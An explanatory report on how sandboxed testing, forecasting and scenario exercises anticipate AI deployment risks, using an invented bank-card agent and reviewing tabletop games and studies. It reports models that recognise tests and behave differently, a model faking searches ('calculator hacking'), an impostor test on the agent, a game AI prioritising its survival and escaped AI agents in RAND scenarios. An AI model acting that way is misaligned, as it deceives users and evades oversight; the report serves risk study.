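# Sandboxed testing and scenario planning for anticipating AI deployment risks: methods and track record

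## What the two tools are and what a track record would show

Sandboxed testing and scenario planning are methods for finding out, before an artificial intelligence system is released, how it might fail. In sandboxed testing, someone runs the system in an environment where its actions should have no effect outside and watches what it does. In scenario planning, a group writes several structured stories about how the future could go and checks a pending decision against each of them. Developers, regulators and researchers use both methods and can easily confuse what each can do.

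Suppose a bank wants to give an AI agent access to its customer accounts. An agent here means a language model with software tools for looking up and changing information. This one would help customers who have lost a card by ordering a replacement, correcting the delivery address and telling them where the new card is. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent at Nubank, a bank with a large business in Brazil. One version had tools to retrieve and update the customer's registered delivery address. An agent that can change an address can send a bank card to a stranger, whereas a chatbot without tools can only give a wrong answer.

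### Sandbox and scenario

The word "sandbox" comes from computer security. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a restricted environment in which an untrusted program can reach only the resources it is authorised to use. To test an AI agent, the tester must both isolate it and supply a small simulated environment of accounts, callers and tools that respond to the agent, because an agent with nothing to act on does nothing worth observing.

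*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents that answer the phone, gives every simulated call a fresh copy of a card-service application with its own database, and the agent's five tools run real queries against that copy. The simulated caller has a goal, some private knowledge, an accent and a manner of speaking. Afterwards a grader can compare what the agent did to the records with what it told the caller. Nubank's engineers used a lighter setup, in which synthetic customers talk to the agent and a simulator intercepts any tool call that would change something and invents a plausible reply. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that because nothing reaches the bank's own systems, the behaviour of those systems, their delays and their side effects stay untested.

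The tester also needs a list of what counts as failure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business agents of this kind, checks for forbidden actions, changes to records that the task did not call for, and disclosures made before a required identity check, among other things.

In a regulatory sandbox, unlike a technical one, a regulator supervises a limited trial of a product under agreed conditions. European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the EU's AI Act, under which these trials can include testing "in real-world conditions". The bank's agent may well be serving real customers in a regulatory sandbox, which it never does in a technical one.

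A scenario is a causally connected account of one way the future could go. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) draws on the many definitions in the literature to reach a similar one, a story about the future that is possible and plausible and refers to external forces. In an invented scenario for the bank, a fraud ring discovers in December that the agent will change a delivery address for anyone who knows the customer's date of birth, and it automates the calls. Holiday traffic hides the rise in replacement cards for nine days. When the bank switches the agent off, it has nobody to take the calls because it let its temporary staff go in October. In another scenario, the agent might work without fault, but the supplier of the underlying model might withdraw it at a week's notice.

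Planners normally write several scenarios, since readers tend to take a single one as a prediction. Scenario planning is the process of developing these scenarios and testing decisions against each one. In a tabletop exercise, people play the bank's fraud desk, its press office or its regulator, and decide what to do as one of the scenarios unfolds.

### Three claims

People who use these tools can draw three kinds of conclusion, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing. "The agent could send a card to a stranger" is a claim about possibility. "It will do so about five times in 100,000 conversations" is a claim about probability. "If it did, the bank could stop the losses within an hour" is a claim about whether a decision holds up, and its truth doesn't depend on how likely the failure is.

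Sandboxed testing is best at showing that a failure is possible. One transcript in which the agent changes an address for an impostor is enough to show this, though some oddity of the test environment may have provoked it. Clean transcripts can't rule the failure out, even if there are a thousand of them.

Estimating probability requires a forecast, which states how likely an observable event is, or how often it will happen, definitely enough to be checked later. In this field, forecasts often concern prevalence, or how often a behaviour occurs per unit of use. Ordinary sandbox tests are poor evidence about prevalence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, point out that test suites generally consist of prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. If the bank's agent fails on 30% of those,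 it does not follow that it will fail with 30% of customers. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The researchers' method starts from real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Because the conversations are a representative sample, the share of bad replies is a direct estimate of prevalence.

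Even then, the estimate holds only for traffic like the sample. The inputs a system receives in use can differ from those used in testing, which is called distribution shift. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and the seasons among the causes. Simulating users can also cause a shift. In Nubank's live service, 89.0% of conversations contained at most 50 words from the customer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. An agent that copes well with a full explanation might do worse when a real customer types only a few words on a phone. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls model-simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones.

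Scenarios serve the claim about decisions. In the fraud-ring story, the bank supposes that the weakness exists and learns something about its staffing that no transcript would contain, without having to assign the story a probability. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate panel, says its own scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Adding detail also makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, which is another reason not to read it as a forecast. If a story has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of about 33%.

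The roles of the two tools overlap somewhat. The bank can give the fraud-ring story to its testers, who can try the date-of-birth trick in the sandbox and see whether it works. They can also test the off switch there. The bank needs other means to discover that the call centre is empty.

### How to score a prediction

The usual measure for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Over $N$ forecasts one takes the average:

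$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Suppose the bank's risk team gives a 70% chance that the agent will send at least one card to a wrong address in its first month. If that happens, the forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$. If it does not, the forecast scores $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better to give that answer every time.

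Forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. When the true frequency of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, a form that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses for AI risk estimates. The first term remains however well the forecaster estimates $q$, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. With $q=0.7$, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25.

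Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated team says 70%, the event should follow about seven times in ten. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 50 of 100 updates to the agent cause a failure, a team that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another team says 90% for half the updates, 45 of which cause a failure, and 10% for the other half, 5 of which do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it has a better score of 0.09, and only its forecasts would help decide which updates to hold back. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) makes the general point that a lower calibration error need not bring a lower Brier score.

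The Brier score over a pool of forecasts equals the inherent variability of the events, minus a credit for telling likely from unlikely cases, plus a penalty for miscalibration. *Scalable Delphi* had panels of language-model personas predict success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. Their pooled score of 0.129 consists of 0.163 for variability, minus a credit of 0.040, plus a miscalibration penalty of 0.006.

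The Brier score is nearly useless for rare failures. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. This 21-fold error adds about 0.0000001 to an expected Brier score of about 0.00035. To compare rates, they therefore mostly report how many times too high or too low a prediction was, which is the natural measure when it matters whether a failure affects one customer in 50,000 or one in 3,000.

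### Four tests of a track record

Williams and colleagues check their predictions after release in three ways that also apply well beyond their own method. All three cover what Murphy (1993), writing about weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?*, called quality, the match between forecasts and observations. The fourth test covers what he separately called value, the benefit that decision makers get from using forecasts.

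1. Did the method name the failure? If the bank's trouble turns out to be cards sent to strangers, that item should have been on the list before launch, in words specific enough to act on. "Security problems" does not count. Nor does a list of 400 failures deserve much credit for containing the one that occurred. Williams and colleagues freeze their list of tracked misbehaviours before release and then look in live traffic for important kinds missing from it.

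2. Did it get the direction of change right? The bank replaces the agent's model and expects fewer wrong addresses and more needless transfers to human staff. Guessing gets half of such calls right. Tiny movements also say little either way, so the comparison between methods that Williams and colleagues emphasise covers behaviours whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

3. Did it get the rate right? This is the most demanding of the four, because anyone with good rates gets the directions for free. The forecast should also beat a lazy rival, namely the assumption that the new version will fail as often as the old one did.

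4. Did anyone act on it? A perfect estimate that sits in a drawer has quality and no value. In Nubank's case the simulated conversations exposed a setup in which the software serving the model lacked the component that reads tool calls. Somebody could fix that before any customer ran into it.

A scenario exercise normally produces no rates, so it would be unfair to mark it down on the third test. The first and fourth tests are fair to both tools. If a scenario set left out what went wrong and changed no decisions, it achieved little, however good the discussion was.

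### Failures that never happened

The fourth test interferes with the other three. Suppose the bank's testers predict 40 misdirected cards per 100,000 conversations. The bank adds an identity check, launches, and counts 2 per 100,000. The check may have prevented the other 38. The estimate may instead have been twenty times too high and the check useless, or the first month's callers may have been unusually easy to handle. The count is consistent with all three explanations, but someone who scores the forecast mechanically will record a bad miss.

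*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) sets out the difficulty in a medical setting. Each case has two potential outcomes, $Y^{(0)}$ without an intervention and $Y^{(1)}$ with one. If $W$ is 1 when a warning triggers action and 0 otherwise, the observer sees

$$Y = Y^{(0)}(1-W)+Y^{(1)}W$$

and so only ever one of the two. If the bank knew that its identity check cuts the risk to a quarter, it could work out that 40 expected failures meant 30 prevented. In general nobody knows that ratio in advance.

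Nubank's engineers used simulated conversations to test a replacement for their agent's model. The replacement failed one information-retrieval check in 35.2% of the conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in service. The engineers reworked the prompt, and failures on that check fell. In the live trial that followed, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points. This is probably a success for the simulation, though two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. But the live trial used the reworked version, so it could not show whether 35.2% was a good estimate of the failure rate customers would have seen without the changes.

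Medicine has longer experience with this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. Measured accuracy may therefore be lowest for the models that prompt the best treatment. A prediction can also look more accurate than it was if doctors withhold a therapy from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, because more of those patients then die.

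Public records of failure leave out a method's successes because they include only the failures that got through. A method that stopped nine failures and missed the tenth appears there once, as a miss. Judging only the forecasts that preceded disasters is also unfair. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) observes that this makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy, because false alarms aren't counted.

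The standard remedy is a comparison group. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign hospitals or teams to receive the model's warnings. With software, unlike in medicine, the bank can also keep the unrepaired agent and run it in the sandbox on conversations recorded after launch. This gives an estimate of $Y^{(0)}$, though its accuracy depends on how faithful the sandbox is. A randomised comparison is hardly an option for the worst failures, since no bank would leave half its customers with an agent it believed could empty their accounts.

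## How scenario exercises are run and what case reports say

Most practitioners build scenarios with the scenario-axes procedure, according to *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review that researchers at the US think tank RAND wrote for the European Environment Agency. Planners choose the two outside forces that matter most and are hardest to foresee, cross them to make four quadrants, and write a story for each. The bank from the previous section, whose figures are invented, could do this in a few meetings.

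### Two axes and four stories

The procedure starts from a specific decision. The bank must decide by September how much the agent may do alone when a customer wants a replacement card sent to a new address. A question like "How will AI change banking?" would be too broad to test anything against. The bank is considering three options. The agent could change the address and send the card the same day. It could change the address while the bank holds the card for 48 hours and alerts the customer at the old phone number. Or a member of staff could approve every change.

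The planners then list driving forces, meaning developments outside the bank's control that would make one option work better or worse. Their list includes the price of stolen personal data, how fraud is organised, the supplier's habit of replacing its models, the regulator's liability rules, customers' preference for chat over phone calls, and the December rush.

The planners rank each force by impact and by uncertainty. The December rush has a large impact, but everyone knows it is coming, so it goes into all four stories. How much customers like chat is uncertain but hardly affects who ends up with the card, so the planners drop it. Two forces rank high on both counts: how organised the fraud is and how stable the agent's underlying model is. It helps that these can vary independently. If the bank had chosen the price of stolen data and the number of fraud attempts, cheap data would nearly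 always come with many attempts, and the stories for two of the quadrants would be very hard to write.

Everyone also has to interpret the axes in the same way. The European Environment Agency describes a study by van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), who observed a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and found three contradictory interpretations of its axes. Participants never resolved the disagreement, and the project's later publications treated the axes in different ways.

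The bank's four stories vary the fraud threat and whether the supplier replaces the model. In Quiet Year, fraud stays amateurish and the model doesn't change. In Fraud Season, a fraud ring automates its calls to the agent. In New Engine, fraud is rare, but the supplier replaces the model with a week's notice, and the new one follows the identity rules less strictly. In Everything at Once, the ring discovers the agent in the same week that the supplier replaces the model.

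For each story, the planners list signs that it has begun. In Fraud Season, callers might give a correct date of birth and then fail the next question, or one address might receive cards for three unrelated customers. The planners assign each sign to a named person and set a threshold at which the bank will act.

Last, they test each option in each story. The table gives the monthly cost in thousands of dollars, counting fraud, staff time and stranded customers.

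| Option | Quiet Year | Fraud Season | New Engine | Everything at Once | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day dispatch | 20 | 600 | 90 | 900 | 720 |
| 48-hour hold | 40 | 110 | 80 | 260 | 80 |
| Staff approval | 120 | 160 | 130 | 180 | 100 |

Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the best option for that story. If $C(o,s)$ is the cost of option $o$ in story $s$,

$$R(o,s)=C(o,s)-\min_{o'}C(o',s)$$

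Same-day dispatch is the cheapest choice in Quiet Year, but in Everything at Once it costs 720 more than staff approval. The 48-hour hold never costs more than 80 above the best option in any scenario. The European Environment Agency calls a strategy robust if it performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible scenarios. One way to make that precise is to compare each option's largest regret, meaning the most it costs above the best option in any scenario, and pick the option for which this is smallest. This method doesn't require probabilities for the scenarios.

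The answer depends on which stories the planners wrote. Suppose the fraud ring first persuades the agent to change the customer's phone number, so that the alert goes to the thieves. Nobody had a reason to think of this story from the two axes. If the three options cost 900, 500 and 200 in this case, the hold has a regret of 300 and staff approval becomes the better choice.

That weakness seems to be general. The European Environment Agency cites an argument that the axes approach tends to exclude surprising developments because they look inconsistent or impossible. It also reports a comparison of scenario studies in which 11 of the 22 included any discontinuity, and none of the studies based on formal models did. Building stories from individual trends and odd events, without fixing two axes first, leaves more room for surprises but takes longer.

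### Turning a story into a sandbox test

Fraud Season makes claims about the agent, the criminals and the bank's own staff. A sandbox can test the claims about the agent. The central one is that someone who knows a customer's name and date of birth can get the agent to send a card to another address.

In a copy of the account system, the testers create an invented customer with an address, a phone number and an active card. They give a simulated caller her name and date of birth but not the answer to her security question. The caller asks for a replacement card at another address and has an excuse, such as a stolen phone or a hospital stay. Many of the calls should be only a few words long, since real customers of such agents write little. Across runs, the testers vary the excuse, what the caller knows and the number of attempts. They count a failure whenever the database shows a new address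 or a card order before the caller has passed the identity check, regardless of what the agent told the caller.

They also need runs where the real customer calls, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass the fraud test. They should decide before testing how they will respond to a failure. For example, they might rule out same-day dispatch if an impostor succeeds even once.

New Engine requires the same tests on a replacement model. The planners may find a scheduling problem before anyone runs a test. If the test suite takes two weeks and the supplier gives one week's notice, the bank will have to switch to an untested model or turn the agent off.

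If no impostor succeeds, the bank has some reason to lower its cost estimate for same-day dispatch in Fraud Season. To find out how its staff would cope once the agent is switched off, the bank can have them work through the scenario together.

### How a tabletop exercise differs

In scenario planning, planners write each story through to its ending before they test any decision. Players in a tabletop exercise see only part of the story and have to decide before they learn the rest. At the bank, the fraud desk might see only a chart of rising card orders and have to decide whether to switch the agent off.

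*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually have no consequences. A full-scale wargame can last a week and take a year to plan. In a tabletop exercise, someone has to decide what follows from the players' moves, which gamers call adjudication. The facilitator often does this, but some games use neutral adjudicators, known as a white cell, or a matrix that weighs each action by the resources behind it.

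What anyone can learn from an exercise depends on how the outcomes of players' actions are decided. If the facilitator rules that a negotiation fails, that result reflects the facilitator's opinion of negotiations. Some exercises avoid this by fixing the next development in advance, but then the players' choices can't affect it.

### Shell, UPS and the missing failures

Scenarios began as a military tool. In the late 1950s researchers at RAND, where Herman Kahn was the leading figure, described states of the world in which a weapons system or strategy would have to perform. Pierre Wack then developed the method at Shell. Before October 1973 his team had shown managers scenarios in which the oil-exporting countries forced up the price of oil. The Arab oil embargo followed, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the common view that scenario planning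 helped Shell significantly outperform its industry, and say the case popularised the technique in business.

The case is good evidence that Shell's planners described the oil shock before it happened, but much weaker evidence that doing so made Shell money. Stronger evidence would include a list of investments that managers changed before October 1973 because of the scenarios, and an estimate of how Shell would have done without them. Oil companies had different sources of crude and different refineries, so we can't tell from one company's results in one crisis how much the planning helped. The best-known account is also Wack's own, published in two magazine articles in 1985.

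UPS, the US parcel company, bought the retail chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001 and gained more than 3,500 shops. Its senior managers had considered four scenarios, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits one of them, "Brave New World", with convincing them to invest in retail. That scenario described a deregulated and globalised market. UPS might have bought the chain anyway, since a parcel company has ordinary reasons to want places where people can hand in parcels.

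The same article describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron. After working through scenarios in which Enron could not support its growth, the credit union reduced its dependence and survived Enron's collapse in 2001. This case is somewhat better because the precaution closely matched the failure. But managers cautious enough to imagine losing their only sponsor might have diversified without a formal exercise. MIT Sloan Management Review itself calls such examples anecdotal.

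Cases like these would exist even if scenarios did nothing. Suppose 200 companies write scenarios that don't affect their performance. At 60 of them, one scenario happens to resemble the next shock, and half of those companies do well for other reasons. Those 30 can sincerely credit their scenarios, while the 30 that did badly are less likely to write an article about it. The four-quadrant design makes a resemblance easier to find, because any outcome the two axes can describe falls into a quadrant.

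Hindsight adds to this, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember the matching scenario as more prominent and convincing than it was in the meeting. Dated minutes would help, particularly if they recorded what the managers intended to do before hearing the scenarios.

The European Environment Agency looked for better evidence in 52 evaluative studies, gathered from experts' suggestions and by following citations. It found little compelling support for the large claims that people often make for scenarios. Only one study, Phelps and colleagues (2001), concretely measured organisational performance. It looked at two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that firms using scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. This correlation may arise because profitable firms can more easily afford planners. No study had gone back to organisations that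 used scenario analysis and thoroughly tested whether it had led them to more robust strategies.

Case reports can still establish that something is possible, much as a single sandbox transcript can. UPS's case suggests that a story can influence a board. Reports of failure are useful in the same way. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), another study in the review, found that managers may reject a scenario that identifies a threat with no viable response. A bank whose three options all failed in Everything at Once might well dismiss the story as far-fetched. Measuring how often scenarios help requires comparing people who use them with people who don't, and the review found only a handful of such comparisons.

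### Exercises that came close

Three government exercises are the usual counterexamples to Shell. In each case, officials had identified problems that recurred when a similar disaster followed.

In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and Louisiana officials worked through Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm with winds of 120 miles an hour that sent water over the levees around New Orleans and forced more than a million people to leave. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House of Representatives committee that investigated the response, concluded that officials had only partly implemented the lessons of Pam.

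Pam's planners closely anticipated what would go wrong in Katrina, but their numbers were far off. They assumed some 60,000 deaths, while official counts for Katrina range from about 1,400 to about 1,800. They also assumed water would flow over the levees, but in Katrina many of the levees and floodwalls broke. Neither error excuses the response to Katrina, because a plan for moving people without cars out of a flooded city would have been just as useful at the lower death toll.

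In Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health bodies and local services responded to a simulated influenza pandemic in its seventh week. Public Health England's report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) found that the government had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when Covid-19 arrived, partly because it had moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry also criticised the assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza. Because Cygnus began with the disease already widespread, participants practised coping with illness and deaths and had little occasion to consider how to stop the spread.

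In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019 with federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China, and it killed 586,000 Americans. The department's after-action report, dated January 2020, described confusion over which agency was in charge, too little money, and a shortage of domestic manufacturing for protective equipment and medicines. The first Covid-19 cases appeared within months of the final session, which left too little time to build factories, so it is harder to blame anyone for ignoring the findings of this exercise.

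People remember these three exercises because the disasters happened, so the three are weak evidence of how often exercises anticipate disasters. They are stronger evidence of whether findings lead to action. Participants in Pam and Cygnus recorded specific gaps that were still there months or years later.

### Scenario sets about AI

For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2030. Two axes were too few for its purposes, so it varied five uncertainties: how capable the systems are, who controls them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and the state of international relations. In one scenario an advanced system does unpredictable damage, and in another AI falls short of expectations. The office offered the scenarios as a way to test policies.

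Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also wrote five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (2025). They used morphological analysis, in which planners list the important parameters, give each a few possible values, and look for consistent combinations. Five parameters with three values each already give 243 combinations, so the planners select mostly by judgement. The centre convened independent experts to criticise its drafts. It also took informal feedback from other AI scenario projects, so agreement between its scenarios and theirs shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

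### AI games and their rules

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build radically transformative AI, a technology its designers compare in importance to the industrial revolution. Players usually form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. Teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and the facilitator then decides what happens.

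Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, mostly with 8 to 12 people. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In the games, company teams often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players formed blocs along national lines, and losing sides often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate.

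The paper reports several limits to this evidence. The results are the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and ruled on the players' actions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared notes throughout, so their impressions are not independent.

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has run a game based on it more than 30 times. The game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when a US company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war.

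The players, their choices and the AI's goals change from run to run. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-hand account of one game, in which he plays the AI and rolls dice to set its values. The result is a system that will put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each half-hour round covers a few months. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, and choosing a different player would not remove that limit.

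Both games produce constant cyberattacks and trouble over Taiwan, but they don't simply confirm each other, because these results come partly from the rules. Intelligence Rising gives each team a stock of "cyber power" to use, and the AI Futures game opens with a theft that has already happened. The AI Futures game also advances AI at the pace set by *AI 2027*, so it is hardly evidence that superintelligence will come soon. *AI 2027* itself drew on more than a dozen earlier tabletop exercises, which makes the evidence somewhat circular. The games don't help assess how the scenario compares with actual events.

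Experienced participants in Intelligence Rising kept choosing to have companies say one thing to governments and do another, although nothing in the description of the game's rules requires this. That is at least a reason for a regulator to ask how it would notice if real companies did the same.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND uses its games to study a narrower question, what officials would need in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading worldwide.

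The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against further moves in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not see how to do both, so they asked for a faster way to trace such attacks. In their discussion, they also used the same kind of reasoning as the bank's table of regrets, looking for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

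The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts, but the mix varied widely between runs. One run had no analysts, and another had eleven analysts and one official. RAND made only small changes to the scenario between runs and did not vary the culprit, so the finding about blame rests on what participants said they would do under each possibility. Assigning different culprits to different groups would test the finding better.

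A later RAND scenario, described in a report also titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), involved the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, who gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each country. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the ministers could put pressure on its developer. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The players had been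 relying on their leverage over FlowGPT's developer, but measures that worked only through that developer could not address the new model.

The officials also debated whether they faced a national crisis at all, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They came away wanting fixed thresholds for escalation, an independent capacity to evaluate models, and a review of how exposed their infrastructure was. These are specific enough that someone could check in a year or two whether any of the three governments has adopted them. RAND's published totals don't show whether changes like these were made. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations. The check that mattered after Cygnus was the inquiry's review, eight years later, of what officials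 had done with the findings.

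## Controlled experiments on scenario use

A bank that works through Fraud Season and then chooses the 48-hour hold can't tell what it would have chosen without the story. Researchers can partly answer this by asking people for a judgement before and after they use scenarios, or by giving scenarios to only some people. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. They then ran three studies with experts.

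### Freight planners before and after a workshop

The researchers held workshops at a US state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Each host wanted advice on freight infrastructure for the next 30 years and invited people who knew the subject, such as owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. The researchers had already built four scenarios with the two-axes procedure.

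A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in an online questionnaire. At the state department and the port, the questions were whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how sure the expert was. The researchers then gave each expert one scenario to read, chosen at random within each type of organisation so that every scenario had a similar mix of readers. At the workshop, experts with the same scenario discussed it together, divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in it, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. Then they answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon they saw the other scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted, and answered it a last time.

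In Study I, at the state department, experts changed their advice or their confidence in 189 of 343 judgements (55%) between the first and last questionnaires. In Study II, at the port, they did so in 198 of 285 (69%). Average confidence hardly changed, going from 0.811 to 0.814 at the port, because some experts became more confident and others less. At the state department, the number of recommendations in favour of the investments fell from 274 to 249.

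It is hard to say how many of these changes the scenarios caused. There was no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give slightly different answers, even without an intervention. Study II also offered seven levels of confidence where Study I had four, so it could record more small changes, whatever their cause.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random variation shouldn't depend on which scenario someone read. After the morning session at the port, 62 of the changed judgements concerned investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of these (63%) had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Another 70 concerned investments that the group had found wasteful, and 48 of these (69%) had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall.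 But the experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful, and the experts had heard their colleagues' arguments before answering again. A good discussion without any scenario might have produced some of this shift.

Experts who started out completely sure changed only about 36% of their judgements in both studies. At the state department, the other experts changed almost 70% of theirs. The scale explains part of this gap, because someone already certain of a "yes" can't become more favourable. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that people discount a scenario that contradicts a firm view, which would make scenarios least useful to the managers who most need them.

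In Study III, at the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to reserving money for that kind of infrastructure, the most flexible. The experts chose the least flexible strategy in 65% of cases before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, and for the most flexible from 7% to 11%.

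This result matters most to the bank because it concerns what people would do. The bank should still be careful with it, because the questionnaire told the experts how flexible each strategy was, and spending a day on several different futures strongly hinted at which answer the organisers hoped for. The significance tests also treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even so, half the choices went to the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that either US infrastructure was in such poor repair that the experts wanted work to start regardless, or scenarios have only a limited effect.

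### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in another

Two of the student experiments seem to contradict each other about how scenarios affect confidence. In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students estimated various quantities and gave a range for each that they were 90% sure contained the true value. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which Schoemaker took as a remedy for overconfidence. In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none before forecasting a quantity, such as world population or the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than reading one.

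Both results can be true, because a range and a confidence rating measure different things. Suppose the head of the bank's fraud desk expects 40 misdirected cards next year and gives a range of 30 to 50. After reading the four stories, she widens the range to 10 to 200, but raises her confidence in the forecast from 6 out of 10 to 8 because she now feels she understands how the losses could arise. Her confidence would have fallen by Schoemaker's measure but risen by her own rating. Kuhn and Sniezek deliberately measured the two separately. Any scenario raised their students' confidence ratings, but the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain the students were about the quantity.

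Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, whereas Schoemaker compared the same students before and after they used scenarios. People who consider a question a second time may think of more that could go wrong and widen their range even without a scenario.

Phadnis and colleagues point out that familiarity may also matter. They report that Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew, such as profit margins and market share. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, instead mention a question about Olympic medals. A scenario can upset a manager's firm view of next year's margins, whereas a student who knows nothing about murder in Chicago will probably feel better informed after reading almost anything on the subject.

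These findings don't show whether scenarios improved anyone's judgement. Widening a forecaster's 90% ranges is an improvement if they contain the truth only half the time, but makes them less useful if they already contain it nine times in ten. Finding out which applies would require comparing the ranges with what happened, and Kuhn and Sniezek's fifty-year forecasts run into the 2040s.

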